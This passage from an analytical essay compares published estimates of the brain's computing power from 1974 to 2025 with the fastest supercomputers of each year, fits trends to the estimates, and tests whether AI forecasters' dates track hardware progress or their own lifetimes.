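- Sarpeshkar's inputs of 1997 (2.4 × 10¹⁴ synapses and 7.5 impulses per second) give about 2 × 10¹⁵, and in 2010 he put the minimum at 6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s.
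- Martins and colleagues estimated in 2012 that the brain's synapses process about 5 × 10¹⁶ bits per second.
- The physicist Max Tegmark suggested 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 2017.
- Markram gave 10¹⁸ in 2012 for a very detailed simulation, and about 4 × 10²⁹ in a 2018 video for a molecular one.

The computer speeds from 1996 onwards come from each year's November TOP500 list, which ranks supercomputers by their speed on a standard test. The list began in 1993, so the earlier speeds are rough peak ratings.

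| Year | Author | Brain, operations per second | Fastest computer, FLOP/s | Brain ÷ computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Moravec | 10¹² | 10⁸ | 10,000 |
| 1988 | Moravec | 10¹³ | 3 × 10⁹ | 3,000 |
| 1989 | Merkle | 10¹³ to 10¹⁶ | 10¹⁰ | 30,000 |
| 1990 | Mead | 10¹⁶ | 2 × 10¹⁰ | 500,000 |
| 1996 | Freitas | 10¹⁴ | 4 × 10¹¹ | 300 |
| 1996 | Malickas | 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ | 4 × 10¹¹ | 90,000 |
| 1997 | Leitl | 10²⁰ | 1.3 × 10¹² | 70 million |
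| 1997 | Sarpeshkar | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 1.3 × 10¹² | 1,000 |
| 1998 | Moravec | 10¹⁴ | 1.3 × 10¹² | 70 |
| 1998 | Bostrom | 10¹⁷ | 1.3 × 10¹² | 70,000 |
| 1999 | Kurzweil | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 2.4 × 10¹² | 8,000 |
| 2002 | Thagard (molecules) | 10²³ | 3.6 × 10¹³ | 3 × 10⁹ |
| 2004 | Furber | 10¹⁶ | 7 × 10¹³ | 100 |
| 2005 | Dix | 10¹⁶ | 2.8 × 10¹⁴ | 40 |
| 2005 | Kurzweil | 10¹⁶ | 2.8 × 10¹⁴ | 40 |
| 2005 | Izhikevich | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 2.8 × 10¹⁴ | 1,000 |
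| 2005 | Bostrom, from Blue Brain | 2 × 10¹⁹ | 2.8 × 10¹⁴ | 70,000 |
| 2006 | Tuszynski (molecules) | 10²⁸ | 2.8 × 10¹⁴ | 4 × 10¹³ |
| 2008 | Sandberg and Bostrom | 10²² | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 9 million |
| 2009 | IBM | 10¹⁸ | 1.8 × 10¹⁵ | 600 |
| 2010 | Sarpeshkar | 6 × 10¹⁶ | 2.6 × 10¹⁵ | 20 |
| 2012 | Martins | 5 × 10¹⁶ | 1.8 × 10¹⁶ | 3 |
| 2012 | Markram | 10¹⁸ | 1.8 × 10¹⁶ | 60 |
| 2012 | Kurzweil | 10¹⁴ | 1.8 × 10¹⁶ | 1/180 |
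| 2015 | AI Impacts | 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ | 3.4 × 10¹⁶ | 2 |
| 2015 | Dettmers | 10²¹ | 3.4 × 10¹⁶ | 30,000 |
| 2017 | Tegmark | 10¹⁵ | 9 × 10¹⁶ | 1/90 |
| 2018 | Markram (molecules) | 4 × 10²⁹ | 1.4 × 10¹⁷ | 3 × 10¹² |
| 2019 | Drexler | 10¹⁵ | 1.5 × 10¹⁷ | 1/150 |
| 2020 | Carlsmith | 10¹⁵ | 4.4 × 10¹⁷ | 1/440 |
| 2025 | Zanichelli | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ | 1.8 × 10¹⁸ | 8 |

Where an estimate is a range, the last column uses the midpoint of the exponents. Sandberg and Bostrom's row uses the middle of the three levels of detail they favoured, and Kurzweil's 2005 row uses the figure on which he based his dates. The estimates mix FLOP/s with bits, clock cycles and synaptic operations, so small differences between them are not meaningful.

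Every estimate before 2012 is higher than the speed of the fastest computer of its year. Of the eight non-molecular estimates from 2012 to 2020, four are below the speed of the fastest computer of their year, by factors of 90 to 440. Authors trying to keep their estimates above the speed of the fastest computers would not have published those four.

### How fast the estimates rose

The slope of a straight line fitted to the logarithms of the estimates gives their average rise per decade in orders of magnitude. The 95% interval is the range of slopes reasonably compatible with the data.

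| Estimates included | Number | Rise per decade | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 31 | 1.3 | 0.1 to 2.6 |
| Without the molecular ones | 28 | 0.9 | 0.2 to 1.6 |
| Also without Moravec's of 1974 | 27 | 0.7 | −0.2 to 1.6 |
| Non-molecular, 1990 onwards | 25 | 0.4 | −0.7 to 1.4 |

The non-molecular estimates rose nearly tenfold per decade. The fastest computers improved about a hundredfold per decade over the same half-century, so in orders of magnitude the estimates rose about half as fast. The rise depends heavily on a few early figures, two of them Moravec's. The 25 estimates since 1990 show no clear trend. About half of them are more than a factor of ten above or below the fitted line, and ten are more than a factor of a hundred from it.

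The three molecular estimates steepen the slope because they are all fairly recent and very large. Their exact values matter less. The slope is also 1.3 with Carlsmith's values, which put both Thagard's and Tuszynski's estimates at 10²¹ instead of the roadmap's 10²³ and 10²⁸.

Von Neumann is missing because he never published a rate for the whole brain. Including the 10¹⁴ that follows from his 1952 lectures would lower the slope for the non-molecular estimates to 0.7. Carlsmith instead credits him with 10¹¹ bits per second, based on the memory calculation in his 1958 book, and using that figure would raise the slope to 1.0.

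The intervals in the table are too narrow because they are calculated as if every row were independent evidence. The 31 rows come from 23 authors or teams, and about half use the same formula, synapses times firing rate. The rows have only about six separate starting points: that formula, the retina, the energy that nerve fibres use, comparisons with AI programs, simulations on real machines, and counts of molecules. If the 28 non-molecular rows count as only 14 independent ones, the interval widens by about 40% and includes zero.

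### When computers caught up

If improvements in computers led authors to raise their estimates, the increases should also have come at particular times. The fastest computer passed 10¹² operations per second in 1997, 10¹³ in 2002, 10¹⁴ in 2005 and 10¹⁶ in 2011.

Moravec raised his estimate before computers caught up with it. He went from 10¹² to 10¹³ in 1988, when the best machine was still 300 times too slow for his older figure. By 1998 he had moved to 10¹⁴, although no computer had yet reached 10¹³. He attributed both changes to his method, which he first based on the retina and then switched from neuron count to volume. If he had been raising his estimate in response to faster computers, he should have raised it again after supercomputers passed 10¹⁴ in 2005, but a passage from about 2008 quoted by the Foresight Institute still gives 100 million MIPS, which equals 10¹⁴.

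His colleagues had also been pushing him toward a lower estimate. AI researchers in 1974 worked on machines that ran at about 10⁶ operations per second, and he recalled that his estimate "was seen as horribly pessimistic".

Moravec's forecast dates moved from about 1984 to the 2020s, but the higher estimates explain only a small part of this. A hundredfold increase in the estimate requires about seven more doublings of computing power. Over the same period, he went from expecting a project costing a few billion dollars to waiting for a $1,000 computer, which requires about 21 more doublings.

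Kurzweil changed his figure in the opposite direction. A supercomputer reached his 10¹⁶ in 2011, and the next year he lowered the estimate to 10¹⁴. The lower number was not new. According to Carlsmith, the 2005 book had two lower figures besides its 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁹:

- 10¹⁴, scaled up from Lloyd Watts's work on how the brain locates sounds
- 10¹⁵, from a University of Texas simulation of 10,000 neurons in the cerebellum, which needed about 10,000 calculations per second for each neuron

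With four figures in one book, he could have defended almost any date for the hardware.

The suspicion fits Dettmers's 2015 estimate best. Dettmers noted that Kurzweil expected computers to match the brain in about 2019, then called Kurzweil's estimate out of date and put the brain at about 10²¹ FLOP/s, roughly 100,000 times higher. He also rated the fastest computer of 2013 at 5.8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for practical work, although it ran at 3.4 × 10¹⁶ on the TOP500's test. Together these choices widened the gap between brain and computer several million times. But the timing doesn't show that he was wrong. He based his figure on signalling inside neurons, and its accuracy depends on how much of that signalling matters for thinking.

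Other writers accepted estimates that computers had already passed. Mother Jones' *Human Power Computers Are Not Too Far Over the Horizon* (2018) called 30 petaflops, or 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, "roughly the consensus estimate". The fastest computer had passed that speed five years earlier. The article gave no source for the consensus, and estimates from the 2010s ranged from 10¹⁴ to 10²¹ FLOP/s, excluding those that counted molecules.

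### Why the figures changed

Part of the rise comes from better counts of neurons. Von Neumann used 10¹⁰, while later estimates used 10¹¹ and then 86 billion. This raises an estimate at most tenfold, and the increase was not steady, since Dix still used 10¹⁰ in 2005, seven years after Bostrom used 10¹¹.

Changes in the assumed firing rate had a larger effect, in the other direction. Merkle, Mead and Freitas assumed 10 impulses per second. Malickas, Bostrom, Kurzweil and Dix then assumed 100 or more, and from 2010 authors used between 0.1 and 5. Tegmark's calculation and the top of Malickas's range both assume 10¹¹ neurons with 10⁴ connections each, but Malickas assumes 1,000 impulses per second and gets 10¹⁸, while Tegmark assumes one and gets 10¹⁵.

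Eleven of the non-molecular estimates can be recalculated with the same firing rate of one impulse per second. This raises the slope from 0.9 to 1.1 orders of magnitude per decade, so changes in the assumed firing rate hid part of the upward trend.

While the assumed firing rates fell, the work assumed for each impulse grew. In the 1990s most authors counted one operation per impulse, and Bostrom counted five. Martins and colleagues' totals imply about 13 bits per impulse at each synapse, Sarpeshkar's 2010 figure about 50 FLOPs, and AI Impacts' conversion from TEPS about 530 FLOPs. Sarpeshkar's two estimates show the effect clearly because both use 2.4 × 10¹⁴ synapses. He lowered the firing rate from 7.5 to 5 impulses per second, but his total rose about thirtyfold because he included the time course of signals, learning and the decision to fire.

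These two changes roughly cancelled out, so the most common kind of estimate, which multiplies synapses by firing rates, has hardly changed in thirty years. The six such estimates from the 1990s (leaving out Leitl's simulation) have a geometric mean of about 10¹⁵·⁹, the three from 2004 and 2005 are all 10¹⁶, and the five since 2010 have a geometric mean of about 10¹⁶·¹.

Most of the increase after the 1990s therefore comes from a change in what people were estimating. Only one row before 2000, Leitl's, describes a detailed simulation, compared with six later rows, not counting the molecular estimates. Markram's two figures differ by a factor of 4 × 10¹¹ because one is for neurons and the other for molecules, not because he changed his mind about how much computing the brain does.

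Projections from supercomputer simulations do depend on hardware, since they start from the speed of the machine that ran the simulation. IBM's team and Markram both arrived at 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, the supercomputer industry's next milestone and 60 to 600 times faster than the best machine of the time. Modha also gave a journalist an estimate of 4 × 10¹⁶ in the same year, and Carlsmith could not tell how he got it. A computer first passed 10¹⁸ in 2022, but no working simulation of a human brain followed, and the 2025 scenario of Zanichelli and colleagues needs 14 times that speed. This is the closest the record comes to showing estimates that rose as computers improved, though their scenario also uses more detailed neurons than IBM did.

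### Dates within a lifetime

The charge that forecasters pick the dates they hope for began with Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab. She noticed that several male colleagues hoped to escape death by uploading their minds to computers. In a 1993 talk, she compared the dates people had publicly predicted for uploading with the years they would turn seventy. According to her colleague Rodney Brooks, the dates matched for each of them. She did not keep the data.

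Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired* magazine, repeated the exercise in 2007 in *The Maes-Garreau Point*. He collected predictions of the Singularity and found that half fell within the predictor's lifetime. From this he proposed the Maes–Garreau law, named after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau. It holds that most favourable predictions about future technology fall just within the predictor's lifetime. His evidence is weak, because half is not a majority and he assumed that everyone would live to 100.

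Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tested the idea on a larger collection of forecasts of human-level AI. In the 55 cases where they could estimate the predictor's life expectancy, only 12 of the predicted dates (22%) fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. Using a later version of the data, AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* found almost no correlation (−0.017) between a forecaster's age and the predicted wait for AI. It added that the law might still hold for uploading, which could save the forecaster's life more directly.

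Armstrong and Sotala found that forecasters favoured dates 16 to 25 years ahead. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, showed that their claim that experts and non-experts made similar forecasts was mistaken. Armstrong and Sotala had misread a column recording how each person reached a prediction, so they counted Good, Moravec and Kurzweil as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong's reanalysis still found that 36% of all forecasts, and 47% of those by futurists, gave dates 10 to 25 years ahead.

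Moravec and Kurzweil were both born in 1948 and named dates around 2029, when they would be about 81. Those dates are about a decade too late to fit the law with Maes's cutoff of age 70, but they fit easily with Kelly's cutoff of 100, which allows almost any date in the first half of the 21st century.

A forecaster who wanted to predict AI within their lifetime would gain little by lowering their estimate of the brain's computing power. If computing power doubles every 18 months, bringing the date forward by 30 years requires an estimate a million times lower. Assuming a larger budget or faster progress would be easier. Moravec raised his estimate twice as he grew older, which made the wait longer. Kurzweil lowered his by a factor of 200 but kept his forecast of 2029.
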